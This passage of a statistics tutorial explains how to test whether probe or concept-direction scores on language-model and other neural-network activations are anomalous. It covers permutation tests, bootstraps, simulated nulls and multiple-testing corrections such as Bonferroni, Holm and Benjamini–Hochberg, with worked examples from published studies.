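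Bates and colleagues also adjust conformal p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of control sets, such as 90%. This raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046 with 1,000 controls, and from 0.048 to 0.21 with 20. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for conformal p-values computed from prompts that don't lead a model to make things up, which also requires a sufficiently large calibration set.

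Sharing a control set also makes the p-values of different test items correlated. If the controls happen to score low, every test item looks more anomalous. With n controls, the correlation between two normal items' p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect grows as the analyst combines more of them. Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of p-values and assumes they are independent, has a false-positive rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three times as many test items as controls and both numbers are large. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common correction for many tests, still controls its error rate on average.

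### Comparing two groups

Testing several items for the same concept lowers the smallest possible p-value. Suppose the analyst in the running example writes two more prompts, and all three test prompts score above all five controls. There are 56 ways to choose three items out of eight. If nothing distinguishes the groups, each choice is equally likely to contain the three highest scores, so p = 1/56 ≈ 0.018.

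| Test items | Controls | Arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 5 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 19 | 210 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

A single test item would need 251 controls to reach the smallest p-value possible with five test prompts and five controls. However, the group test gives one p-value for all five prompts, so it doesn't show which of them is unusual. The prompts also have to be independent. Comparing five test prompts from one template with five controls from another is closer to comparing one item with one, where the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

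If the analyst made each control by editing one test prompt, the null hypothesis only allows labels to be swapped within pairs, which gives fewer arrangements than shuffling all the labels. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. Pairing can still be worthwhile because it removes differences between prompts that would otherwise hide the effect.

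The analyst can use any statistic to compare the groups, including AUROC. Its variance under the null hypothesis follows from the ranks. With n₁ test items, n₂ controls and N = n₁ + n₂, let R be the sum of the test items' ranks, counting from the lowest score. Then

AUROC = (R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁n₂)

If nothing distinguishes the groups, the test items hold a random selection of n₁ ranks from 1 to N. One such rank has variance (N² − 1)/12. The sum of n₁ ranks drawn without replacement has variance n₁n₂(N + 1)/12, and dividing by (n₁n₂)² gives

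variance of AUROC = (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)

With five items in each group, the AUROC has a variance of 11/300 under the null hypothesis, or a standard deviation of 0.19. An AUROC of 0.8 is only 1.6 standard deviations above chance. Of the 252 possible arrangements, 19 have an AUROC of at least 0.8, so the exact p-value is 0.075. With 20 items in each group, the standard deviation is 0.092, and an AUROC of 0.7 is 2.2 standard deviations above chance.

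### Permutation tests for a trained probe

The variance formula applies to scores from a direction that the analyst fixed in advance. If the analyst trains a probe on the same data, even with cross-validation, the training adds variation that the formula leaves out. A permutation test can include it by repeating the training on shuffled labels:

1. Shuffle the labels among independent units, such as templates or problems, and keep all the data from one unit together.
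2. Refit everything that used the labels, including the selection of features, the concept direction and the probe.
3. Repeat the choice of layer, and record the statistic at the layer that wins.
4. Do this m times and count the number of shuffles, b, whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, explain that a label-permutation test assesses whether the classifier has found a real connection between the data and the labels. The test doesn't show whether that connection comes from the concept of interest or from an unrelated difference between the groups.

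The right way to shuffle labels depends on the study design. *Detecting sleep deprivation from running biomechanics using machine learning classification* measured each runner both rested and sleep-deprived, in several recordings. For each shuffle, either all of a runner's labels were swapped or none were, with the choice made at random for each runner. Shuffling single recordings would have treated repeated measurements of one runner as independent. The researchers also reran feature selection for each shuffle but, to save computation, kept the probe settings chosen with the real labels. Those settings were chosen using only the training data, so reusing them probably matters less than reusing the selected features would.

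Brain researchers have studied the refitting step most closely, because they often train classifiers on scans from a few people. *MVPA permutation schemes* distinguishes shuffling the labels once before cross-validation from shuffling them separately in each fold, and notes that the first preserves more of the data's structure. In simulations, *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) found that only repeating the entire cross-validation on every shuffled dataset gave valid results. *Local brain connectome parameters across the spectrum of clinical cognitive decline* describes repeating the full procedure in each of 1,000 shuffles, which meant ranking the brain regions again, selecting the best ones and retraining the classifier. This gives regions the same chance to separate the groups by luck in the shuffled data as in the real data.

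A binomial test that treats each test fold as a coin flip is quicker than a permutation test, but it can understate or overstate significance. In 1,000 simulated datasets without a signal, *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* found no significant results with this test, although a 5% test should give about 50. When the researchers tested every block of data ten times and counted each repetition as a separate flip, the test greatly overstated significance.

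Repeating the choice of layer in each permutation matters even when each layer's probe is unbiased. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a language model's answers to medical questions are correct. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.557 across the 16 combinations of model and writing style and reached 0.622 in one. The result still looks sound, because the AUROCs with real labels were 0.710 to 0.770. However, the fair baseline for a best layer is closer to 0.56 than to 0.5.

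The added 1 in (b + 1)/(m + 1) counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that many published tools leave it out and so understate p-values by about 1/m. These tools return zero if no shuffle beats the real result. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula with the added 1 is exact if the shuffles are distinct and none repeats the real arrangement. Running more shuffles can't make up for missing data. With one test item and five controls, about a sixth of random shuffles reproduce the real arrangement, so p stays near 1/6.

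Refitting the probe for each shuffle of the labels can take little compute. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tests whether a model's activations show that a benchmark was in its training data. The probe uses ridge regression, whose held-out predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels. Braun computes that matrix once per layer, so each shuffle takes one multiplication. Braun estimates that a thousand shuffles for 24 layers and 2,000 items take seconds on a laptop. In simulations without contamination, a test that held the fitted probe fixed gave false positives in up to 8.7% of cases at a nominal 5%, while the permutation test with refitting stayed between 2.0% and 2.5%.

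Braun's test subtracts a baseline to allow for superficial differences between the benchmark and the comparison texts. The test still treated this baseline as fixed, although its estimate depends on a random split of those texts. Across repeated splits, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. When Braun included this variation, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

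### Shuffling labels without refitting

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether code from diffusion language models would pass its tests. These models fill in masked text over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. A follow-up on one of them, DiffuCoder-7B, used 95 attempts, five at each of 19 problems. The researchers split the problems into five folds. For each fold, they computed the difference between the average activations of passing and failing attempts in the other four, then projected the held-out attempts onto it. At the best layer, the AUROC for ranking attempts at the same problem was 0.842.

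To get a null distribution, they shuffled the labels within each problem 200 times but kept the projections from the real labels. They repeated the choice of layer for each shuffle in the comparison with the model's own confidence, but in the analysis of the final layer they picked the best layer first and then computed its null distribution. They disclose all of this, say that a proper test would refit the directions, and don't claim significance.

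A short calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how much the missing refit can matter. Suppose there are only two folds, A and B, and d_A and d_B are the differences between the passing and failing averages in each. Apart from scaling, the direction from A separates the attempts in B by d_A · d_B, and the direction from B separates the attempts in A by the same amount, so the two folds provide only one result. Shuffling the labels while the projections stay fixed removes this dependence, so the two results vary independently and chance errors partly cancel when the analyst averages them.

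With five folds, the same thing happens for every pair of problems in different folds. The shuffled results have about half the variance they should, so their standard deviation is too small by a factor of √2. If the null distribution is roughly normal, a test at a nominal 5% level has a false-positive rate of about 12%, and one at a nominal 1% level has a rate of about 5%.

Each DiffuCoder problem has five attempts, split one to four or two to three, so by the variance formula for AUROC, its AUROC has a null variance of 0.125 or 0.083. The average over 19 problems then has a standard deviation between 0.066 and 0.081. The observed 0.842 is 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations above chance, or 3.0 to 3.7 if we multiply the standard deviation by √2. The probe probably picks up a real signal, but these figures don't yet account for choosing the best layer.

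### When every p-value is 1/201

In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) scored 636 short sentences from −5 (despair) to 5 (compassion and peace) and sorted them into seven ordered tiers. Probes then predicted the scores and tiers from the representations of five models. Zhao shuffled the labels 200 times, refitted the probes each time, and calculated p-values with the add-one formula. All ten p-values were 1/201 = 0.00498.

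This p-value reflects only the number of shuffles Zhao ran, because none of the 200 did as well as the real labels. It would be the same whether the real result was just above the best shuffle or far above it. The probes explained 63% of the variance in scores for the weakest model and 79% for the strongest, but the p-values are the same. Running 9,999 shuffles would lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.0001, and 636 sentences can be arranged in far more ways than that.

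The same problem hides differences in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which uses 100 shuffles to test probes on recordings of brain activity. Two probes that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people have AUROCs of 0.836 and 0.860, and both have p = 1/101 = 0.0099. The first is 4.6 standard deviations above its shuffled average, but the second is only 3.1 above because its shuffled AUROCs vary more (a standard deviation of 0.114, compared with 0.073). A third probe, which distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, has an AUROC of 0.670, which might have passed for a modest success without the shuffles, but its p-value is 0.099.

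Zhao's test has two further limits that more shuffles wouldn't remove. First, for one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Zhao chose layer 24 after a preliminary search for the layer that best matched the labels, and the shuffles don't repeat that search. The probe explained 78% of the variance at that layer, which is probably too much to result from the search alone. Second, the null hypothesis that labels and representations are unrelated is easy to reject. A baseline that used only word frequencies explained 44% of the variance and would almost certainly pass the same test. Comparing the probe with that baseline gives better evidence that the models represent something beyond vocabulary.

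### What the assumption of normality buys

In the running example, the t correction gives p = 0.017 and the rank test gives 0.17. The rank test uses only that 1.55 is the highest of six scores, so it would give the same p-value for 1.21 or 155. The t correction also uses the distance between 1.55 and the controls, and converts it to a probability by assuming that the null distribution is shaped like a normal distribution above the highest control.

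The next table shows how much this assumption improves detection when it is correct. It gives the share of anomalies each test detects if the anomalies' scores average three standard deviations above the mean of normal scores and have the same spread.

| Controls | Significance level | t-test | Rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 73% | 0% |
| 19 | 5% | 88% | 85% |
| 19 | 1% | 65% | 0% |
| 99 | 1% | 73% | 68% |

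Once there are enough controls for a rank p-value to reach the significance level, the rank test loses only a few percentage points of power compared with a test that assumes normality. Its average false-positive rate also holds for a null distribution of any shape, so an analyst with 19 controls and a 5% level has little reason to assume normality.

With five controls, a test at that level requires assuming a shape for the score distribution. A histogram of scores from a few hundred ordinary prompts can support assuming a normal tail down to about 1%, where several prompts lie beyond the threshold, but not at 4 sigma, because even 1,000 normally distributed scores would usually include none that far out. Reporting both p-values, 0.17 from ranks and 0.017 from the t-test, shows readers how much of the evidence depends on the assumed shape.

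## Bootstraps and simulated nulls

An analyst with five controls can still generate thousands of numbers using a bootstrap or a simulated null. A bootstrap resamples the controls, while a simulated null repeats the analysis on something that lacks the property of interest, such as random noise or an untrained network. Both methods can expose errors in an analysis, but neither provides new normal prompts.

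### What a bootstrap estimates

A bootstrap draws n values with replacement from the n observed values, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates how much the statistic would vary if the analyst collected the data again.

Hesterberg (2014) stresses in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that a bootstrap distribution is centred on the observed statistic, whatever value the null hypothesis specifies. In one example, a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic television channels and ten of paid channels. The basic channels averaged 2.34 more minutes. The bootstrap distribution of this difference is centred on 2.34, with a standard error of 0.76, so it is not a null distribution. Shuffling the channel labels does give a null distribution, which is centred on zero and yields a one-sided p-value of 0.005 for the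 difference.

In the running example, the analyst can resample the five controls and recompute the z-score of the test prompt's score of 1.55 each time. The middle 95% of these z-scores runs from 2.6 to 9.6, and the lowest possible is 2.3. Treating the share of z-scores at or below zero as a p-value would give p = 0, although the t-test gave 0.017 and the rank test 0.17. Counting how many resampled control scores reach 1.55 would also give zero, because no resample can contain a score above 1.2.

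To get a null distribution from a bootstrap, the analyst must first make the data satisfy the null hypothesis. When comparing group averages, the analyst can shift the scores so that the averages are equal. Hesterberg advises against this because it is inaccurate for skewed data and can create impossible values. Tilting instead keeps the observed values but resamples them with unequal probabilities, chosen to satisfy the null hypothesis. For two groups, a permutation test is usually more accurate than either method.

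For a single test prompt, the null hypothesis is that its score comes from the same distribution as the controls. To simulate this, the analyst can draw a sixth value from the five controls along with each resample and compute its z-score against that resample. In the running example, 190 of the 15,625 equally likely outcomes have a z-score of at least 3.48, so p = 0.012. These outcomes occur when the resampled controls happen to lie close together, which is also the main reason the t distribution has heavy tails. But this p-value assumes that normal scores can take only the five values seen in the controls, so it is no more trustworthy than the t-test's.

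### What goes wrong with five controls

Five controls have 5⁵ = 3,125 ordered resamples. Order doesn't affect the mean or standard deviation, so only C(9, 5) = 126 of them are distinct. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on credit-risk scores, reports a simulation in which 1,000 resamples of five values included about 117 distinct ones. Drawing a million resamples would estimate the frequencies of the 126 more precisely, but add no information about normal prompts.

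Resamples also vary too little. Resampling treats the five controls as a population, whose variance is Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/n, rather than dividing by n − 1. The standard deviation is therefore √(4/5) = 0.894 times what it should be, or about 11% too small. In the running example, it is 0.141 instead of 0.158. Computing the control standard deviation with a divisor of n, the default in NumPy, introduces the same error and raises the test prompt's z-score from 3.48 to 3.89.

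When the analyst resamples several groups separately, the size of each group determines how much the bootstrap underestimates the standard error. Hesterberg gives the example of a British government department that wanted to bootstrap a survey with two people in each stratum. The standard errors would have been 29% too small, however many strata there were.

A resample can also consist of one control repeated five times, with probability 5/5⁵, or 1 in 625. The standard deviation is then zero and the test prompt's z-score is infinite. This happens in about 16 of 10,000 resamples, so the average and standard deviation of the bootstrapped z-scores are meaningless. Some programs add a small constant to the denominator, but then both depend on the constant. Another 9.6% of resamples contain only two different controls and can also give very large z-scores.

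Using percentiles avoids the infinite values but still gives a poor interval. If scores are normally distributed, the exact 95% interval for how far the test prompt lies from the true normal mean is about 1.0 to 5.9 true standard deviations. The bootstrap interval of 2.6 to 9.6 is too high at both ends, because resampled standard deviations tend to be too small and the z-score divides by them.

Bootstrap intervals for AUROC have similar problems. The credit-risk paper simulated scores for five borrowers who defaulted and 250 who didn't, with a true AUROC of 0.716. In 100 repetitions, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 81 or 82 times, depending on the version, while intervals based on a normal approximation contained it 88 times. When scores could take only 17 values, the counts fell to 73 or 74 for the bootstrap and 81 for the normal approximation. Having 250 borrowers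 in the larger group didn't make up for having only five in the smaller one. A later section recalculates the results of a published model scanner that also relies on bootstrap intervals.

### Cluster, studentised and parametric bootstraps

A cluster bootstrap helps when several prompts share a template, because it resamples whole templates and keeps all the prompts in each one. Suppose 50 prompts come from five templates, with a correlation of 0.5 between prompts from the same template. Resampling individual prompts would make the standard error of the control mean too small by a factor of about 2.5. Resampling templates would make it only 11% too small. With only five templates, however, there are again only 126 distinct resamples.

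A studentised bootstrap helps with skewed data. It divides each resample's deviation from the observed estimate by that resample's own standard error:

t* = (resampled estimate − observed estimate) / (resampled standard error)

The analyst then uses the percentiles of t* instead of those in the t table. Hesterberg found that, for the mean of an exponential population, the ordinary t interval needs about 4,800 observations to bring its error rate on each side within 10% of the intended rate, while the studentised bootstrap needs 101. The studentised bootstrap is therefore useful for comparing averages over a hundred or more prompts, but with five controls its denominator can be zero. It also does little for a test of one prompt, where the p-value depends on the tail of the score distribution itself.

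A parametric bootstrap fits a distribution to the controls and draws new scores from it. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution and repeatedly draws five controls and a test score, the resulting z-scores follow the t distribution with its usual scaling. The p-value in the running example is again 0.017, so the simulation adds nothing there. It is useful when no table exists, as with the median-based score M or the highest of several correlated scores. The results depend on the assumed shape, and five controls are too few to check it. Still, Hesterberg suggests that assuming a shape may be better than ordinary resampling for the very smallest samples.

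A smoothed bootstrap is a compromise. It adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s/√n to each resampled value, which is 0.071 in the running example. The variance becomes

(n − 1)s²/n + s²/n = s²

so the resamples no longer vary too little, and they can't be constant. Two other remedies for low variance are to draw n − 1 values instead of n, or to leave out one control before drawing n. With five controls, these make constant resamples more common, at 1 in 125 and 1 in 256.

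Ordinary resampling can't calibrate a threshold set at the highest control either. With five controls, about two thirds of resamples include the highest one, and the rest have a lower maximum. No resample can exceed that control's score, although a sixth real prompt easily could.

### Four kinds of simulated null

A simulated null can supply as many draws as the analyst can afford to compute, but each kind rules out a different explanation for a high score:

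| Simulated null | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions with the concept direction's length and the activations' covariance | Does the prompt score higher on this direction than on arbitrary ones? | Do normal prompts also score high on it? |
| Noise unrelated to the labels, run through the whole analysis | Does the analysis itself produce false positives? | Do real activations contain clusters or confounds that the noise lacks? |
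| The same network with re-initialised weights | Would an untrained network give the same result? | Would training on anything at all be enough to produce it? |
| Other networks trained without the property | Does the result depend on this particular training? | Are there enough of these networks, and do they differ in other ways? |

### Noise through a whole analysis

Hai and Li tested whether linear probes could read demographic information, such as a person's gender or age, from a language model's activations. They measured AUROC by five-fold cross-validation and averaged it over five random ways of splitting the data. The textbook standard deviation under the null hypothesis, σ₀, doesn't account for cross-validation. It is the square root of the AUROC variance given earlier.

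Their experiment E9 therefore replaced the activations with noise that had no connection to the labels. It kept the rest of the protocol, including the pool of template sentences, the mixture of sentences with and without demographic markers, the five splits and the probe settings. They repeated this 1,000 times in most settings and 400 times in those with 768 dimensions. One of the 12 settings was deliberately faulty, because it drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680 and so contained duplicates. At a nominal 5% level, the false-positive rates were:

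| Standard deviation used in the test | 11 valid settings | Faulty setting |
|---|---|---|
| σ₀/√5, as if the five splits were independent | 22% to 32% | 37% |
| σ₀ | 6.7% to 11% | 22% |
| 1.4σ₀ | 1.7% to 4.1% | 12% |

Dividing by √5 is the worst mistake because it treats the five splits as independent results, when they rearrange the same sentences. For the same reason, 10,000 bootstrap resamples are not 10,000 independent results.

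The second row has too many false positives, mostly because cross-validation makes the AUROC vary more than the textbook formula predicts. As in the DiffuCoder example, results from different folds are not independent. The measured standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀ in the valid settings. If the true standard deviation is 1.2σ₀, the usual cutoff of 1.645σ₀ is only 1.37 true standard deviations above chance, and a normal distribution exceeds that 8.5% of the time.

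Hai and Li chose the multiplier of 1.4 as a safety margin to cover the largest inflation in the valid settings. It makes the test conservative, and detecting the same effect takes 1.4² = 1.96 times as much data. A single held-out split needs no correction, because σ₀ is then exact. When Hai and Li applied the multiplier to 216 results from real models, 162 of the 176 nominal detections remained. The other 14 all came from datasets where at most 10% of the sentences had a demographic marker.

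The figure of 1.4 applies only to this protocol, so an analyst with a different probe, number of folds or sample size has to run noise through their own analysis. In the faulty setting, duplicates raised the standard deviation to 1.92 times σ₀ and even the cautious test failed, so the simulation should copy the sampling as well as the statistics.

Noise also lacks the structure of real activations. Hai and Li therefore ran their probes, including two nonlinear kinds, on real activations from neutral sentences with randomly assigned labels. They found no signal in any of the 72 tests. But the neutral sentences still carried gender information, because a probe trained only on sentences with explicit gender markers could distinguish those about stereotypically male occupations from those about stereotypically female ones, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.87. An analysis can therefore pass a noise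 test and still detect something other than the concept the analyst intended.

### Untrained and differently trained networks

Replacing a network's weights with random ones tests whether a result depends on training, but the test is weak because random weights can also change the scale and spread of the activations. A stronger test uses random weights that preserve some statistics of the trained ones, such as the singular values of each weight matrix. A later section describes such tests on language-model probes.

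In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) combined untrained networks with networks trained for other tasks. They studied physics-informed neural networks, which take a position and a time as input and learn to solve a differential equation. They trained three networks on each of 12 equations and recorded activations at 20,000 points on a grid of positions and times. The concepts were physical quantities, such as the steepness of the solution, which they calculated from independent reference solutions.

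They used two scores. The first was the R² of a linear probe, the share of a concept's variance that the probe explains at held-out points. The second came from a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each activation as a combination of learned directions called atoms. For each concept, they found the atom whose strength correlated most closely with that concept across the grid.

Shuffling each concept's values over the grid points gives one possible null distribution. When Patil and colleagues did this, every concept scored more than 5 standard deviations above its shuffled versions. These scores were useless as evidence, because the real values vary smoothly over the grid and shuffling turns them into noise. Almost any network computes smooth functions of position and time, so almost any smooth quantity will match its activations better than noise does.

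A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows how easily this happens. Across 4,000 independent held-out points, the correlation between an atom and a shuffled concept has a standard deviation of 1/√4000 ≈ 0.016, so a correlation of 0.08 is 5 standard deviations above zero. If smoothness leaves the grid with only about 40 independent regions, the standard deviation is about 0.16, and the same correlation is only half a standard deviation above zero. Shuffling labels among neighbouring tokens of a text would cause the same problem.

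Patil and colleagues instead ran the whole analysis on null networks. For each of the six equations they used to develop the method, the null networks were five untrained networks and the 15 networks trained on the other five equations. A concept passed if its average score in the networks trained on its own equation exceeded the 95th percentile of the null networks' scores.

Of 25 concepts, 13 passed with the best atom and 16 with the probe, although all 25 had passed the shuffling test. For the heat equation, no concept passed with an atom and only one passed with the probe. The networks had solved that equation to within 0.1%, but its solution is so smooth that probes on every null network reached an R² close to 1. By contrast, the solution of the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, develops a sharp shock. The probe's R² for that solution's steepness was 0.850, compared with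 0.425 for the null networks.

The clearest results concern the separate terms of each equation. An advection term describes how the flow carries a quantity along, and a diffusion term describes how it spreads out. After seeing the results for Burgers, Patil and colleagues registered five predictions and then trained networks on three new problems. For these, the null set had 23 networks. The probe's R² values were:

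| Problem | Term | Trained networks | 95th percentile of null networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (development) | Advection | 0.450 | 0.074 |
| Burgers (development) | Diffusion | 0.657 | 0.072 |
| Burgers, new starting condition | Advection | 0.993 | 0.558 |
| Burgers, new starting condition | Diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 0.996 | 0.819 |
| Modified Burgers | Diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 |
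| Advection–diffusion | Advection | 0.999 | 0.763 |
| Advection–diffusion | Diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 |

All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual checks passed. One prediction, a negative control, was that the size of the solution should not beat the null networks by more than a small margin, because any network can represent it.

The diffusion terms are stronger evidence than the advection terms. A simple formula based on position, time and the network's output explained 81% to 96% of the variance in the advection terms for the new problems, so a probe could find those terms in any network that represents its own output. The same formula explained only 36% to 70% of the variance in the diffusion terms.

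Beating the null networks doesn't establish what a score represents. Training failed on one equation for a fast-moving wave, yet all four of its concepts beat the null networks when scored by their best atoms. One concept was a coordinate that moves with the wave, and its correlation with its best atom was about 0.95. But this coordinate is mostly time, and the correlation fell to −0.04 after adjusting for time.

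The null set is also small, and Patil and colleagues note that it mixes untrained networks with differently trained ones. By the rank formula, a network that beats 20 independent null networks has p = 1/21, or 0.048. These 20 are not fully independent, because the trained ones are three runs on each of five equations. If runs on the same equation are nearly identical and the untrained networks count as one kind, there are only six kinds of null network and the smallest p-value is 1/7, or 0.14. Patil and colleagues do not make this calculation. It matters most for the concepts that barely passed and less for a result like 0.991 against 0.149, especially one predicted in advance.

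### Thousands of random directions and five prompts

Random directions require the least compute of any simulated null, because the analyst can reuse stored activations. They should match the concept direction's length and reflect the covariance of the activations.

Suppose an analyst builds a direction v by subtracting the mean activation of n controls from that of n concept prompts. If the concept doesn't affect the activations, v has mean zero and covariance (2/n)Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, so v tends to point along directions in which activations vary a lot. To simulate null directions with the same tendency, the analyst can estimate Σ from a separate set of ordinary prompts, draw random vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and rescale them to the length of v.

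Matching only the length of random directions can make the null distribution far too narrow. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1,000 and the others have a variance of 1. Scores along random directions that ignore the covariance have an average variance of 5,095/4,096 = 1.24, or a standard deviation of 1.1. Scores along a typical direction of the same length that matches the covariance have a standard deviation of about 14. A meaningless concept direction would therefore look extreme against the first set. However, directions that match the covariance can be nearly identical to one another, as in the Qwen model described earlier, so a thousand draws may be equivalent to only a few independent ones.

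Even well-matched directions can't replace control prompts. Suppose that in the running example, the test prompt's scores on 10,000 random directions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Its score of 1.55 on the concept direction is 5.2 standard deviations above the mean and probably higher than all 10,000, which gives p = 0.0001. But if the controls' scores on random directions have the same distribution, the lowest control score on the concept direction, 0.8, is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and has a p-value of about 0.004, so the scores of all five normal prompts would be significant at the 1% level. The concept direction responds to something all six prompts share, perhaps their format.

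A better use of random directions is to compute the test prompt's z-score against the five controls on each one. If the prompt is unusual in general, it will have large z-scores on many random directions, and its 3.48 on the concept direction won't stand out. This tests whether the anomaly is specific to the concept, but it doesn't measure how often a normal prompt would score this high on the concept direction.

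For example, suppose 10% of normal prompts contain a quotation, and quotations raise the score on this concept direction but on few others. The chance that none of five controls contains a quotation is 0.9⁵ = 59%. If none does, a normal test prompt with a quotation would look anomalous on the concept direction and ordinary on nearly all the random ones, just as a real anomaly would. Adding random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would be applied to the same six prompts. It takes 29 independent controls to bring the chance that none contains a quotation below 5%.

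## Testing many layers and concepts at once

With five controls, a normal prompt has a 1.7% chance of reaching the running example's z-score of 3.48 on any single test. The analyst ran 640 tests, one for each combination of 32 layers and 20 concepts, so about 11 of them should reach 3.48 by chance. The score of 1.55 is evidence only if a search of this size would rarely produce a result as extreme from a normal prompt.

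### Defining the family of tests

The family of tests consists of every result the analyst could have reported as a finding. If the analyst also tried three ways of combining tokens and two sets of baseline words, the family has 640 × 3 × 2 = 3,840 members, even if only one combination appears in the write-up. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, which describes how a brain-imaging consortium pools its data, similarly recommends that the correction cover the different measurements and hypotheses as well as the locations in the brain. The analyst should list the tests before seeing any test scores, because the list is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

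At a 5% level, testing 20 concepts at each of 32 layers (640 tests) produces an average of 32 false positives per normal prompt. Correlation between tests doesn't change this average, but it changes how the false positives are distributed across prompts. If the tests were independent, nearly every normal prompt would have between 20 and 45. If the 32 layers carried identical information and the 20 concepts were independent, 36% of normal prompts (0.95²⁰) would have none. The rest would have at least one concept that was significant at all 32 layers, but this agreement would be no stronger evidence than significance at one layer.

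Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. They distinguish the local p-value for one place in the data from the global p-value for the whole search. But correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix a bad control set. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, a classifier's scores varied with particle mass, so controls from neighbouring mass ranges were not exchangeable with the test data. This produced an apparent excess of about 46 sigma from background events alone. A result that extreme would remain significant after correcting for any realistic number of tests.

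### Four procedures

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the flagged results, counting the share as zero when there are none. Four common procedures control one or the other at a level α. Each sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with a threshold:

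| Procedure | Controls | Threshold for the k-th smallest p-value | Which results it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate | α/m | All that pass |
| Holm | Family-wise error rate | α/(m − k + 1) | All before the first failure |
| Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) | False discovery rate | αk/m | All up to the last pass |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) | False discovery rate | αk/(m·c) | All up to the last pass |

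In the last row, c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests and 7.04 for 640.

Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.0052, 0.016, 0.018 and 0.030, with the other five above 0.1. At α = 0.05, the thresholds are:

| k | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
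| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0180 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| Results flagged | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Holm flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that it is easier to calculate. BH flags the third p-value, 0.016, even though it exceeds its threshold of 0.015, because the fourth p-value is within its own threshold.

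When the prompt is completely normal, every flagged result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, the probability of flagging anything. An example in *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* can mislead on this point. It describes 1,000 tests under the null hypothesis, where Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.00005 and BH at 5% might flag about 200 results, roughly 10 of them false. That would require about 190 real effects. If there were none, and the tests were independent, BH would flag anything in only 5% of datasets.

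### Correlated layers and shared controls

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid however the tests are correlated. The probability that at least one of m events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so m tests at level α/m have a family-wise error rate of at most α. But when tests are correlated, Bonferroni thresholds are so strict that they tend to remove real signals too, according to *Multiple comparison correction methods for whole-body magnetic resonance imaging*. If the 32 layers were duplicates of one another, the scan would contain only 20 distinct tests and a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 would be enough, but Bonferroni would still require 0.05/640 = 0.000078.

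*Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss on a dataset of product prices. Its prediction intervals were meant to contain all 16 prices at once 90% of the time. Uncorrected intervals did so 50% of the time, and Bonferroni-corrected intervals did so 96% of the time. Two methods that account for correlation achieved 90%, with intervals 27% and 29% narrower than Bonferroni's.

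Whether BH controls the false discovery rate can depend on what the tests share. When an analyst screens many independent prompts with one fixed score, the p-values depend on each other only through the control set. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive in a strong enough sense for BH to still control the rate on average.

That proof doesn't cover a scan of many layers and concepts for one prompt. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out that these p-values also share the test input, which makes them highly dependent in ways the proof doesn't allow for. For instance, two concept directions can be nearly opposite, so that a high score on one goes with a low score on the other. BH may still work well in practice, but it has no guarantee here. BY is valid under any dependence, but it divides every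 threshold by c. Over 640 tests, BY at 5% is as strict as BH at 0.7%.

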